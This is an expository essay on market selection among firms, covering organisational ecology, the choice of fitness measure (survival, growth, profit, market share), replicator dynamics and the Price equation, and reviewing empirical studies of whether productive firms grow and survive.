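Selection can favour good rules only if firms keep their rules, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose that bakeries that decide well grow by 10 per cent a year, those that decide badly shrink by 10 per cent, and each group starts with half the town's ovens. If every bakery keeps its way of deciding, the good deciders have 88 per cent of the ovens after ten years. Now suppose that each bakery chooses its way of deciding by tossing a coin every New Year. Some bakeries still grow large through a run of lucky tosses, but they are no more likely than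 the small ones to decide well next year. On average, bakeries that decide well have half the ovens in the tenth year, as in the first. Winter later wrote that without a causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next's "there could be no natural selection and no evolution".

Partial forgetting also greatly limits the good deciders' share. If a fifth of the ovens in each group switch to the other way of deciding every year, perhaps because managers leave, that share levels off at about 57 per cent. The market reward for good decisions is the same in all three cases.

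Winter's remark about generations would fail the three-part test as a selection claim, because it does not identify which firms are fitter. It is closer to a necessary truth of the kind Sober defended. It is useful because it directs researchers to a testable question, namely whether a firm that decided well last year tends to decide well this year.

Even when firms keep their rules, profit maximisers need not be the only survivors. In one of Winter's cases, two other rules survive alongside the maximising rule because they happen to lead to equally profitable actions at the final price. Similarly, if the most profitable number of loaves is 400, a bakery that always makes 400 earns the same as one that calculates the best number, and selection favours neither. If flour then becomes more expensive and the best number falls to 350, the calculating bakery cuts its output and the other does not.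 An economist who trusted Friedman's argument would predict that both would cut back, and would be wrong about the second bakery until losses removed it. This failure matters because economists wanted the theory chiefly to predict how firms respond to changes.

A new round of losses may also take a long time. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competing organisations took very long to reach a steady state, and weaker strategies often survived if they had become established early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, a firm's performance depends on its skill and on luck. When luck carries over from year to year, as it does for a bakery beside a new railway station, and extreme luck is fairly common, outstanding performance comes increasingly from luck, and selection works against the most skilled firms. Persistence is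 necessary for selection to favour good decisions, but something other than the decisions, such as luck, may persist.

### Counting foundings and deaths

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman made persistence central to their theory. In 1977 they founded organisational ecology, which studies populations of restaurants, unions or newspapers much as ecologists study populations of birds, and in 1989 they set it out in a book. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, state its main principle, which is that organisations have great difficulty changing once they are founded, so populations change mostly because new organisations appear and old ones dissolve. Researchers in this field therefore count foundings and deaths and study what raises or lowers each rate. If organisations really are so rigid, they meet Winter's first condition almost automatically.

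Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, quotes a strong form of the principle from the 1989 book, that the present features of organisations "reflect historical conditions at the time of founding rather than recent adaptations". The mechanism is that organisations are difficult to change. This claim can be tested, because a researcher can record when a company began and how it was organised then, and the claim would be false if old companies had remodelled themselves to look like young ones.

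Freeman and Hannan (1983) made a more exact claim about specialists and generalists. Organisation theorists had generally expected generalists to do better wherever conditions vary a great deal, because they spread their risks. Freeman and Hannan argued that the length of the swings matters too. Specialists should die less often than generalists when bad spells are severe but brief, because they can survive them, while generalists should last longer when bad spells are severe and long. The two theories therefore differ on which firms will die more often when swings are large but short. Researchers can test this without circularity, because they can measure how varied a restaurant's menu is and how long slack seasons last without knowing which restaurants closed. Singh and Lumsden found that the available data agreed with the ecologists, though too few people had studied the question.

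The ecologists' account of how age affects survival is less secure. Young organisations fail more often than old ones in most of the data. Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favours reliable and accountable organisations, and that organisations become more reliable as their members learn their roles. If the only evidence that an organisation is reliable is that it has survived, this explanation is circular.

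The death rate of organisations can fall with age even if none of them improves. Take 100 new bakeries, half with a 40 per cent chance of closing in any year and half with a 10 per cent chance. In the first year, 25 per cent close. By the fifth year most of the weak ones have gone, and only about 15 per cent of those remaining close, although no bakery's own risk has changed. Hannan allowed for such hidden differences in 1988 and still found that the risk fell with age. Singh and Lumsden nevertheless wanted researchers to measure the underlying qualities directly, since age may be a proxy for several of them.

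Critics also disputed the borrowed vocabulary. In 1988 the sociologist Ruth Young questioned whether biological terms such as species, birth and death suit organisations, and Freeman and Hannan published a rebuttal the following year. Singh and Lumsden give the ecologists' general defence, which is that populations of organisations sometimes change as animal populations do, so it makes sense to try the same models on them. They say critics mistake this for explaining organisations by biology or by metaphor. That is a fair answer to a complaint about analogy, but the vocabulary can still make the counts misleading. By Dollimore's account, Hannan and Freeman treat a merger as a birth and an acquisition as a death. If a trait attracted buyers to the master bakers who sold out, it would therefore appear to have caused their firms' deaths.

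In 2009 the philosophers Reydon and Scholz raised a deeper objection, that organisational ecology is not Darwinian at all. Organisational ecologists define a population as a set of organisations that share a form. An organisation with a new form therefore falls outside the set by definition, so the population can lose members but cannot evolve into anything new. Biologists instead define a population by descent and by interactions among its members. Reydon and Scholz also held that selection requires inheritance, and the ecologists had no account of inheritance. On this view, differences in which organisations survive amount only to sorting. They concluded that organisational populations "do not have what it takes to participate in evolutionary processes".

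Dollimore accepts the criticism of how ecologists define populations, but considers their theory incomplete rather than un-Darwinian. Hannan and Freeman assumed that knowledge passes from one organisation to another but never explained how. Dollimore would fill the gap by treating organisations as interactors and looking for the replicators they carry.

Neither side in this dispute names a trait that makes some organisations succeed, so the three-part test doesn't apply to their claims. The dispute does not affect the prediction about specialists and generalists, because that prediction concerns subset selection, which requires no copying. Inheritance affects which kinds of organisation open later. If people who open restaurants copy the ones that lasted, the successful kind becomes more common with each round of openings. If they copy failed restaurants just as readily, each round brings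 back the failing kind, and closures have to remove it again.

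## Should a firm's fitness be measured by survival, growth, profit or market share?

Alchian looked at profits, Winter's model followed the growth of firms, and Hannan and Freeman counted deaths. All of them could say that selection favours fitter firms, but they measured fitness differently. The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank the same firms differently. A firm can make good profits and never grow, or survive for decades while making very little. Even within one industry in a single year, selection can favour productive firms by one measure and unproductive firms by another.

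### Survival

To measure survival, a researcher lists the firms that exist at one date and checks which still exist at a later one, scoring survivors 1 and the rest 0. With records over many years, the researcher can instead use the length of each firm's life, or the hazard rate, which is roughly the proportion of existing firms that die in a year. Survival applies equally well to a bakery, a bank and a hospital, and measuring it requires no financial accounts. It is also necessary for other kinds of success, since a firm that has closed can't grow or make a profit.

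Survival is a difficult measure of fitness because it is hard to decide what counts as a company's death. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies that were publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009, and treated a company as dead once it stopped reporting sales. They found that about half of the companies disappear within roughly ten years, and that the risk hardly depends on a company's age. But 45 per cent of these deaths were mergers and acquisitions, while only 4.5 per cent were bankruptcies and 3.5 per cent liquidations. A company that its owners took private also counted as dead, even if it was thriving.

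The finding about age may not contradict the organisational ecologists, whose data mostly show young organisations failing more often than old ones. Daepp and colleagues date a company's birth from its first sales report in the database, not from its founding, and their figures exclude companies that failed before they could sell shares to the public.

*Enterprise death*, a glossary entry from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts only businesses that dissolve without involving any other enterprise, so it excludes mergers, take-overs and break-ups. Under that rule, nearly half of the North American deaths would not count. Academic studies also vary in how they identify deaths. *Understanding firm exit* (Cefis, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 142 articles, points out that researchers who rely on a firm's removal from a register can't tell bankruptcy, closure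 and acquisition apart. Some researchers infer a death from a gap in the accounts, such as three consecutive years without sales or assets. The OECD study *Business Dynamics in Europe* found that such difficulties, together with differences in the minimum firm size for inclusion in the data, can have sizeable effects on the results.

With better data, researchers can distinguish the ways firms disappear, but a closure still need not mean failure. Cefis and colleagues cite research on business families who would rather shut a secondary business than sell it to a stranger, because they identify with the business.

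Firms can also survive for reasons that have little to do with performance. In *Permanently Failing Organizations*, Meyer and Zucker distinguish performance from persistence and argue that many organisations perform badly but persist anyway, contrary to the traditional view among economists that efficient organisations constantly replace inefficient ones. For example, the owners of a loss-making factory may want to close it, but the workers, the suppliers and the town council all have reasons to keep it open, and together they may succeed.

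A small firm may survive because its owner insists on carrying on. In *Survival of the Fittest*, Gimeno and colleagues (1997) proposed that each firm closes when its performance falls below its own threshold, and that the threshold of a new business depends on what else its owner could do. Suppose that one baker makes £25,000 a year but could earn £35,000 managing a supermarket bakery, while another makes £20,000 and could earn only £15,000 elsewhere. The first baker has good reason to close and the second to stay open, although the first has the more profitable shop. Owners who enjoy running a business, or who would find it hard to change occupation, also have lower thresholds. Gimeno and colleagues tested the model on 1,547 entrepreneurs with new businesses in the United States and found strong support for it.

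Gimeno and colleagues link the threshold to facts that one can establish beforehand, such as the owner's chances of another job. If the only sign of a low threshold were that the owner had stayed open, using it to explain survival would be circular. A claim about survival can therefore pass the three-part test and still show little about how good a business is, because the trait that keeps a firm going may be its owner's lack of a better option.

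Over short periods, survival is also too coarse a measure to distinguish firms. If half of all firms disappear within ten years at a steady rate, about 93 in every 100 survive a given year. All 93 get the same score, whether they doubled their output or barely stayed in business.

### Growth and market share

Growth does distinguish among survivors. To measure it, one divides a firm's size at the end of a period by its size at the start. A firm's market share rises exactly when the firm grows faster than its market does. Economists express this with replicator dynamics, an equation that Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, write as

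s′ᵢ = sᵢ × Wᵢ / W̄, where W̄ = Σ sᵢWᵢ

Firm i has a share of sᵢ at the start and s′ᵢ at the end. Wᵢ is its absolute fitness, here its growth factor, so a firm that grows by 20 per cent has a W of 1.2. W̄ is the average fitness of all firms, weighted by their shares.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, make the same product. Their outputs are 50, 30 and 20 at first, and 50, 36 and 34 a year later, so their growth factors are 1, 1.2 and 1.7. The share-weighted average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.2, which is also the growth factor of the whole market, from 100 to 120. C's share therefore rises from 20 per cent to 20 × 1.7 / 1.2, or about 28 per cent. B grows by a fifth, the same rate as the market, so its share stays at 30 per cent. A's output is unchanged, but its share falls from 50 to 42 per cent. The weighting matters because the simple average of the three growth factors is 1.3,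 and dividing by that would give new shares that add up to only 92 per cent.

When W is the growth that occurred, the equation is true by arithmetic, so no evidence could refute it. It becomes a theory once someone predicts W from something else, such as a firm's costs.

Growth and changes in market share are strong candidates for the firm's counterpart of reproductive success, because they determine the makeup of the industry the following year. If customers move from A to C, more of the industry's output comes from C's methods, even though no firm has opened or closed. Which firm counts as fitter can depend on whether the change in share is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A firm that goes from 1 to 2 per cent of the market has doubled its share, while one that goes from 40 to 44 per cent has raised its share by a tenth. Replicator dynamics uses these ratios, so the small firm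 is fitter by that measure, although the large firm has gained four times as many percentage points.

Market share also depends on how one defines the market. Suppose a town's bread sales fall from 100 to 90 while its cake sales rise from 40 to 60. An efficient bread maker keeps its sales at 60, so its share of the bread market rises from 60 to 67 per cent. A mediocre cake maker raises its sales from 20 to 28, but its share of the cake market falls from 50 to 47 per cent. If all baked goods count as one market, the bread maker's share instead falls from 43 to 40 per cent and the cake maker's rises from 14 to 19 per cent.

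This is a practical problem because official data usually group firms by industry. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2016), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, point out that an industry is a collection of markets and that many firms sell in several of them. They think this is a major reason studies of whole industries have given mixed results, and they cite clearer evidence of selection in the narrower German market for compact cars.

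Researchers must also choose how to measure a firm's size. A bakery that installs a mechanical mixer may produce 20 per cent more loaves with 10 per cent fewer staff, so whether it has grown depends on which we count. The choice of measure also mattered in Coad's (2007) *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, which found that French manufacturers' past profits had a positive effect on their growth in sales and employment but a negative effect on their growth in value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services).

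A firm can even gain market share because another firm is efficient. Suppose two flour mills are each tied to one bakery by a long-term contract. The first mill spends 30p on the flour for a loaf and its bakery spends 50p on baking it, while the second mill spends 25p and its bakery 65p. Ignoring profit margins, the first pair can make a loaf for 80p and the second for 90p. The first bakery wins customers and orders more flour, so its mill gains share in the flour market despite its higher costs. Cantner and colleagues found that less efficient suppliers could gain share in this way in simulations of a three-layer chain of suppliers, manufacturers and distributors. They made the extreme assumption that sales of the finished product entirely determine how much each supplier produces. A real mill could look for other customers, and a bakery could change its mill if switching were cheap enough.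 But where such ties are hard to break, a supplier's market share partly measures the fitness of its customers.

### Profit

Profit is attractive as a measure of fitness mainly because it links a firm's traits to its survival and growth. A better method lowers costs, which raises profit, and the firm can use that profit to expand. An analyst can also read this year's profit in the accounts without waiting to see whether the firm survives or grows. To compare firms of different sizes, analysts divide profit by sales, output or invested capital.

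The last step, from profit to expansion, is the weak one. In the models of Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, profitable firms expand because they invest. Cantner and colleagues write down a simple version of this assumption:

g = λ(p − c)

Here g is a firm's growth rate, p the price it gets for a unit of output, c its cost per unit, and λ (lambda) the share of its profit that it invests in new capacity. Suppose a loaf sells for £1.00 and each pound a bakery invests lets it bake one more loaf a year. A bakery with costs of £0.80 a loaf that invests half its profit grows by 0.5 × 0.20, or 10 per cent. A rival with costs of £0.90 a loaf that also invests half its profit grows by 5 per cent.

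If every firm has the same λ and sells at the same price, the difference between a firm's growth and the average is λ(p − c) − λ(p − c̄), where c̄ is the average cost weighted by market share. The price cancels, leaving λ(c̄ − c). A firm therefore gains market share when its cost is below average and loses share when its cost is above average, as in the replicator equation with lower cost as higher fitness.

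λ may differ between the bakeries. If the owner of the 80p bakery invests only a fifth of the profit, that bakery grows by 0.2 × 0.20, or 4 per cent. If the owner of the 90p bakery invests three fifths, that bakery grows by 0.6 × 0.10, or 6 per cent, so the less profitable bakery grows faster. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, warn that even in a fairly simple model of competition, differences in how much firms want to expand can seriously obscure the link between productivity and growth.

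A firm can also profit for reasons other than good methods, such as a lack of competitors. An owner who works seventy hours a week without a wage reports more profit than one who pays a manager to do the same work.

A more technical objection to using profit as fitness comes from Price's framework, in which a member's absolute fitness is the number that multiplies its current size to give its later size. Survival and growth both fit this definition. Profit does not, because a bakery that loses 10p on every loaf has a negative profit but cannot have a negative size next year. An analyst can use profit to predict fitness, or can treat it as a trait and ask whether profitable firms become more common. This suggests that, in selection explanations, profit is one of the causes of success. It is also a kind of success for the owner, but whether it affects the population depends on what the owner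 does with it.

### One year, three answers

Firms A, B and C show how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose their productivity (output per worker) is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, so that C, which grew fastest, is also the most productive. Did selection raise the industry's productivity that year?

The Price equation gives an answer for each measure of fitness. If we divide the version given earlier by average fitness, it becomes

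Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

In this equation, z is a firm's productivity, z̄ is the population's average productivity, w is relative fitness (W / W̄), and Δ means the change over the year. The first term on the right is the selection effect, and the second is the change within firms, weighted by fitness. The selection effect is the sum, across all firms, of three numbers multiplied together: the firm's share, its relative fitness minus 1, and its productivity minus the average.

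Start with growth of output as fitness. Average productivity, weighted by output, is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.160. The firms' relative fitnesses are 1 / 1.2, 1.2 / 1.2 and 1.7 / 1.2, or 0.833, 1 and 1.417. So the three contributions to the selection effect are:

- A: 0.5 × (−0.167) × (−0.16) = 0.013
- B: 0.3 × 0 × 0.04 = 0
- C: 0.2 × 0.417 × 0.34 = 0.028

They add up to 0.042, allowing for rounding. A's contribution is positive because the average rises when an unproductive firm loses share. No firm changed its own productivity, so the second term is zero, and the average rises from 1.160 to 1.202. (If A had raised its productivity from 1.0 to 1.1 during the year, the second term would also have been 0.042, and selection and improvement would have contributed equally.)

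Weighting by workers gives a slightly smaller selection effect, about 0.037. The firms employ 50, 25 and 13.3 workers at the start and 50, 30 and 22.7 at the end, so average productivity (the industry's total output divided by its total workforce) rises from 1.132 to 1.169.

If fitness means survival, it does not depend on how much a firm makes, so each firm counts once and average productivity is (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.233. All three firms survived, so each has a relative fitness of 1 and the selection effect is zero.

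Finally, suppose that three newcomers opened during the year and copied A's method, perhaps because it is the easiest to learn. Their output is negligible, so the calculation based on output hardly changes. But if we count firms by the method they use, A's method has gone from one firm to four, while B's and C's still have one each. Measured this way, selection has lowered average productivity from 1.233 to (4 × 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5) / 6 = 1.117.

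| Fitness measured by | Fitness of A, B and C | Average before | Average after | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 1, 1.2, 1.7 | 1.160 | 1.202 | +0.042 |
| Survival of firms | 1, 1, 1 | 1.233 | 1.233 | 0 |
| Firms using the method | 4, 1, 1 | 1.233 | 1.117 | −0.117 |

None of these answers is wrong. Productive firms produced a larger share of the industry's output than before, but a larger proportion of firms used an unproductive method. Whether selection favoured productivity that year therefore depends on how fitness is measured.

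The definition of death can also create a selection effect. Suppose the newcomers never appeared, and C bought A on the last day of the year and left it to run as before. A researcher who counts a takeover as a death would say the least productive firm had died. The survivors, B and C, started the year with an average productivity of 1.35, so the selection effect is 1.35 − 1.233, or +0.117. Yet every worker is doing the same job as the day before. C's own average productivity has fallen because it now owns A's business, but in the Price equation that fall is change within a firm, not selection.

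### Selection on several traits at once

The firms so far have differed in only one trait, but real firms differ in many, and some traits tend to occur together. If careful owners keep costs low but are also reluctant to invest, the bakeries with the lowest costs will tend to have the lowest λ, and may grow slowly.

Holm and colleagues adapted a method from biology to deal with this. Their equation for two traits, when no firm changes its own traits, is

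Δz̄₁ = β₁ Var(z₁) + β₂ Cov(z₁, z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two traits, and Δz̄₁ is the change in the average of the first. The selection gradient β₁ measures how much relative fitness rises with the first trait when the second stays fixed, and β₂ is the equivalent for the second trait. Var(z₁) is the variance of the first trait. The covariance Cov(z₁, z₂) is positive if firms with more of one trait tend to have more of the other. So the first term is the change in the first trait due to selection on that trait, and the second is the change due to selection on the second trait.

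Holm and colleagues give the example of wage costs and workforce adaptability. Suppose firms grow faster if their wage costs are low, and also if they can easily change the size and make-up of their workforce. But frequent staff changes are expensive, because experienced people leave and new ones need training, so adaptable firms tend to have higher costs. The two effects may cancel out, leaving average wage costs and average adaptability unchanged even though both traits affect every firm's growth.

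They also simulated the problem with 100 firms of equal size and three traits. The first trait slowed a firm's growth, and the other two sped it up. When the traits were independent, the results were as expected, and in a typical run the average of the first trait fell by 0.376. When the first two traits were almost inseparable, with a correlation of 0.95, the average of the first trait rose by 0.079 in one run, although the trait slowed growth as much as before.

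Holm and colleagues attribute such reversals to the link between the first two traits, but their figures show that the link accounts for only part of the reversal in this run. The direct effect of selection on the first trait, which is harmful, was −0.53. The link with the second trait added 0.50, which left the total slightly negative. The third trait was supposed to be independent of the first, but the two happened to be correlated among those 100 firms. That correlation added 0.11, which was enough to make the harmful trait spread. The link alone would be enough if the second trait, which is helpful, had a large enough effect on growth.

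Growth can also raise a firm's costs through wages, because a growing firm needs more staff and may have to offer higher pay to attract them. In a single year's figures, the fastest-growing firms might then have higher costs than some firms that aren't growing, even though they may be growing because their methods are better.

If low-wage firms become more common in an industry, that does not show that low wages helped them grow. They may have grown despite the low wages, because of some other trait that low-wage firms tend to share. The method of Holm and colleagues can separate the two explanations only if the researcher has measured the other trait. It also assumes complete data on the population and fairly stable traits, and firms come closer to having stable traits than regions or whole industries do.

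The opposite inference also fails. A researcher who shows that low wage costs help firms grow, other things being equal, might predict that wage costs in the industry will fall. They will not fall if the firms with low wage costs have other traits that slow their growth.

### The question each measure answers

Survival is the right measure for someone who needs a firm to keep existing. A bank considering a ten-year loan wants to know which traits make firms last. It also needs to distinguish between the ways firms disappear, because it will probably be repaid if another company buys the borrower but may not be if the borrower goes bankrupt.

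A government that wants to know whether production is moving to better firms should look at growth or at changes in market share. It should measure size by output if it cares about how the country makes its goods, and by number of employees if it cares about where people work. In either case, the firms it compares have to be real competitors. Otherwise, when demand for cake rises, bad bakers who make cake will seem to be outcompeting good bakers who sell other things.

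The level of a firm's market share, as distinct from changes in it, is a poor measure of current fitness because it reflects the firm's whole history. Firm A had the largest share in both years, though it was the least productive of the three firms and the only one losing share. The level does matter to a competition authority that suspects a firm of dominating its market.

An investor choosing between two bakeries wants to know their profits, and so does an economist explaining why one of them could expand. The economist must also find out what the owners did with the money.

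Someone who wants to know how widespread a way of working has become should count the firms that use it, whatever their size. Fitness is then measured by how much other firms imitate a method, and by that measure A's method was the fittest in the example.

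## Do productive and profitable firms in fact grow and survive?

The claim that fitter firms grow is true by definition if fitness means growth, but it can be tested if fitness means productivity or profit. Economists have tested it on tens of thousands of firms, and in many industries the productive and profitable ones grew hardly any faster than the rest. This result is a problem for theories of market selection, but it also partly answers the charge of circularity, because it shows that the claim can be false.

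Sales growth differs widely from firm to firm, and most of these studies report how much of that variation a trait explains. If productivity explains 20 per cent of the variation, predicting each firm's growth from its productivity leaves four fifths of the variance unexplained.

### Profits that do not turn into growth

In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, Coad followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Growth also affects profit, and some firms are always better at both, so a simple correlation between the two would mislead. Coad instead used system GMM, a method that draws on firms' earlier figures to isolate the effect of past profit. Past profit had a small effect on growth, while growth had a strong effect on profit. Coad advised theorists to assume "total independence between the two". Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) endorse this advice in *Growth and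 survival of the 'fitter'?*.

*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) suggests that more productive firms are more profitable, but that more profitable firms don't grow faster. The study covers manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. It sorts the firms within each industry into fifteen equal groups by productivity, measured as value added per worker. The more productive groups had clearly higher profit margins, but average growth was about the same in all fifteen. Average growth was also about the same across groups when firms were sorted by profit margin.

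The differences in productivity were large enough to matter. Bottazzi and colleagues report that in 2004, a firm near the top of an Italian industry produced between 3.3 and 8.6 times as much value per worker as one near the bottom of the same industry.

Coad, Rao and Tamagni, in *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms*, studied the order in which firms' employment, sales and profits grew between 1989 and 1997. Firms tended to take on staff first, then sell more, then make more profit. They found little growth in sales or employment after a rise in profit, and concluded that "profits, once made, are not reinvested". However, their calculations required positive profits, so they left out loss-making firms, which are the most likely to be short of money for expansion.

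### Productivity and growth in established firms

Bottazzi and colleagues also followed individual firms over time and found that a firm grew faster in years when its productivity was higher relative to its industry. They estimated that productivity typically accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in growth, and most often less than 3 per cent. These figures may be too low. By their formula, productivity accounts for 4.8 per cent of all variation in growth among Italian meat processors, but they treat this as 4.8 per cent of the 22 per cent that their whole model explains, and so arrive at 1 per cent. Applied as they define it, the formula gives 3 per cent for Italian dairies, 20 per cent for footwear and 24 per cent for knitwear, but less than 1 per cent for French spinning and weaving.

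Their method had another limitation. Suppose one bakery is always more productive than another and always grows faster. A regression with "fixed effects", which gives every firm its own constant, attributes this lasting difference in growth to the constant and not to productivity. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) corrected for this by adding each firm's average productivity to the regression, and also included the previous year's productivity. The sample was 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees, between 2000 and 2007 (from 2001 in Germany). The table gives the result for the median industry in each country.

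| Country | Firms | Selection's share of productivity growth | Variation in yearly sales growth explained by productivity | Variation in average growth over several years explained by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% | about 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% | about 15% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% | about 10% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% | about 15% |

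The third column comes from a decomposition similar to the Price equation, in which shifts between firms count as selection. Nearly all the growth came from firms improving their own productivity. Selection was no stronger in Britain and America, whose markets are thought to be freer, than in France. Particular industries were not consistently selective across countries either. In French textiles, shifts towards more productive firms accounted for 57 per cent of productivity growth, but in the other three countries workers moved towards less productive textile firms.

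The decomposition depends heavily on how one measures a firm's size. The table uses shares of employment, so a firm that sells more with the same staff does not count as having gained. When Bottazzi and colleagues weighted Italian firms by employment, shifts towards firms that were already productive contributed 41 per cent of productivity growth, but when they weighted the same firms by sales, the contribution was minus 30 per cent. With employment weights, a separate term contributed minus 45 per cent because firms that raised their productivity tended to lose employment share. That may reflect restructuring more than perverse selection, since a firm that dismisses its least productive workers becomes both smaller and more productive.

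Selection seems to affect small firms more, at least in some countries. Dosi and colleagues compared firms below and above 250 employees in industries where both groups had raised productivity. Selection accounted for a larger part of the small firms' contribution to productivity growth than of the large firms' in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones, but in only 11 of 20 French and 9 of 16 German industries.

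### Being productive and becoming productive

All these firms were established manufacturers. Dosi and colleagues (2017) used the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed independent American businesses of every kind from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Removing firms with incomplete accounts left 863 firms and 3,720 yearly records. Productivity explained between 19 and 21 per cent of the variation in sales growth, and profit as a share of sales explained 1.4 per cent.

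The details support selection less than the figure for productivity suggests. Other things being equal, a firm with 10 per cent higher productivity this year grew about 3.9 per cent more, but one with 10 per cent higher productivity last year grew about 3.6 per cent less. A firm that was 10 per cent ahead in both years therefore gained almost nothing, while one that had just pulled 10 per cent ahead gained 3.9 per cent. When the researchers separated the level of productivity from changes in it, the changes accounted for nearly all of the variation in growth that productivity explained. The level explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in growth, by the figures in their tables. The same pattern appeared among the established manufacturers in all four countries.

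Replicator dynamics predicts the opposite, that what counts is whether a firm's costs are below average and not whether they are still falling.

The effect of changes in productivity on growth may also not be selection. Suppose a bakery with four workers sells £200,000 of bread a year and buys £80,000 of flour and other supplies. Its value added is £120,000, or £30,000 per worker. An office block opens next door, and the bakery's sales and purchases both rise by 10 per cent. If the same four people do the extra baking, value added per worker rises to £33,000. The accounts show productivity and sales both rising by 10 per cent, but the office block caused both increases.

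Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that any effect of growth on productivity would probably make selection look stronger than it is. They tested whether past growth predicted later productivity and concluded that it did not, but this test cannot detect an effect within the same year. The Italian evidence suggests that the same-year effect is large. Coad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between sales growth and productivity growth in the same year, but productivity growth was only very weakly associated with later sales growth. Productivity's share of 14 to 21 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit. By the three-part test, same-year productivity is not a fully independent trait, because sales are used to calculate both fitness and success.

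The link between productivity and growth also varies with the type of industry. Among the American start-ups, changes in productivity explained 20 per cent of the variation in growth in low-technology industries but 11 per cent in high-technology ones. They explained 20 per cent where many firms shared the market and 17 per cent where a few large firms dominated. They probably explained 23 per cent in manufacturing and 21 per cent in services. Dosi and colleagues report the reverse, but they appear to have swapped the labels, because the row they call services has 528 records, the same number as manufacturing has elsewhere in the paper.

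The difference between high and low technology may be fairly recent. Decker and colleagues found that more productive American firms added more jobs between 1981 and 2010. Dosi and colleagues report that Decker's group also found that this link had weakened since the early 2000s, especially among young high-technology firms. The Kauffman data end in 2011, so they cannot show whether the weakening continued.

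### Which firms close

The evidence on survival supports selection more strongly. The Kauffman survey distinguishes closures from sales and mergers, so Dosi and colleagues could count only businesses that had shut for good. In a given year, 9.1 per cent of the least productive fifth of firms closed, compared with 4.3 per cent of the most productive fifth. At those rates, a firm would have a 46 per cent chance of surviving eight years if it stayed in the bottom fifth, and a 71 per cent chance if it stayed in the top fifth.

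Unlike growth, survival depended on a firm's level of productivity and not on recent changes in it. Theories of selection predict this, and the arithmetic of the bakery next to the office block cannot explain it. Yet productivity accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in closures. About 29 per cent of the firms that closed were in the two most productive fifths, compared with the 40 per cent expected if productivity made no difference. A study of American manufacturing plants in the 1970s had found nearly the same proportion of closures in the top two fifths.

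Profit had no significant effect on survival in the regressions, but the simple counts show a nonlinear relationship that a linear regression would tend to miss. Among firms in the bottom fifth by profit margin, 9.4 per cent closed in a given year. The rate fell to 6.3 per cent in the next fifth and stayed between 5 and 6 per cent in the top three. Firms with very low profits were more likely to close, but above a modest level, more profit made little further difference, as one would expect from Alchian's argument.

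The number of owners and their age, education and work experience explained about 11 per cent of the variation in closures, more than productivity did. This fits Gimeno and colleagues' finding that people with better options elsewhere close businesses that others would keep open.

Bellone, Musso and colleagues (2006), in *Productivity and Market Selection of French Manufacturing Firms in the Nineties*, found that selection in 14 industries favoured more productive firms between 1990 and 2002, but that new firms faced harsher selection than established ones. The same group's later work on France, summarised by Dosi and colleagues, found that profitability was the main influence on survival and mattered more as firms aged. The American firms were at most eight years old, so the results for them may understate how much profit matters later in a firm's life.

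### Productive in loaves or in pounds

In all of these studies, productivity is an amount of money per worker. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker each day and sells them for £1.00 each, while another makes 80 and sells them for £1.50. The second makes fewer loaves but takes in £120 per worker, compared with £100 at the first. If their supplies cost the same per loaf, the second will look more productive in the accounts. It may be able to charge more because its bread is better or because it has no competitors nearby.

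In a 2008 study of American producers, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson distinguished physical productivity, the quantity a producer makes from its inputs, from the prices it can charge. According to Bottazzi and colleagues, the study found that producers with higher physical productivity seemed less able or willing to charge high margins, so they tended to pass some of their advantage on to customers. Cantner and colleagues describe the study's model, in which physical productivity, prices and shifts in demand together determine which producers succeed.

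This matters for any claim that selection has made an industry more efficient. If customers prefer the cheap bakery, selection will favour the firm that looks less productive in the accounts, and an economist using them will conclude that selection is weak or perverse. If rich customers keep the expensive bakery going, selection will favour the firm that makes fewer loaves per worker, but the same economist will conclude that it is raising efficiency.

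### Why the link is so weak

Random errors in the accounts would weaken any link between productivity and growth, but they probably don't explain most of the weakness. A firm that scored high one year by mistake would not tend to score high again the next, but Bottazzi and colleagues found that firms' relative productivity hardly changed from year to year. Persistent errors are a more serious possibility. For example, a firm can look efficient because it charges high prices. Replacing value added per worker with a measure that also counts capital made little difference in either study led by Dosi.

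Firms may also be competing in much narrower markets than those used in the statistics. Dosi and colleagues point out that a Fiat 500 does not compete with an Audi A4, nor an Audi with a Ferrari. Comparing the three makers' productivity is therefore little help in predicting which will grow, but if Fiat improves, it may win customers from other makers of small cars. This could explain why changes in productivity matter more than levels, though the office-block arithmetic could explain it too. The best evidence for narrower markets is that selection is clearer among German compact cars. According to Cantner and colleagues, the study that found this measured fitness by a car's quality relative to its price, based on four product characteristics. The result therefore supports two explanations, that the usual markets are too broad and that customers select on traits other than productivity.

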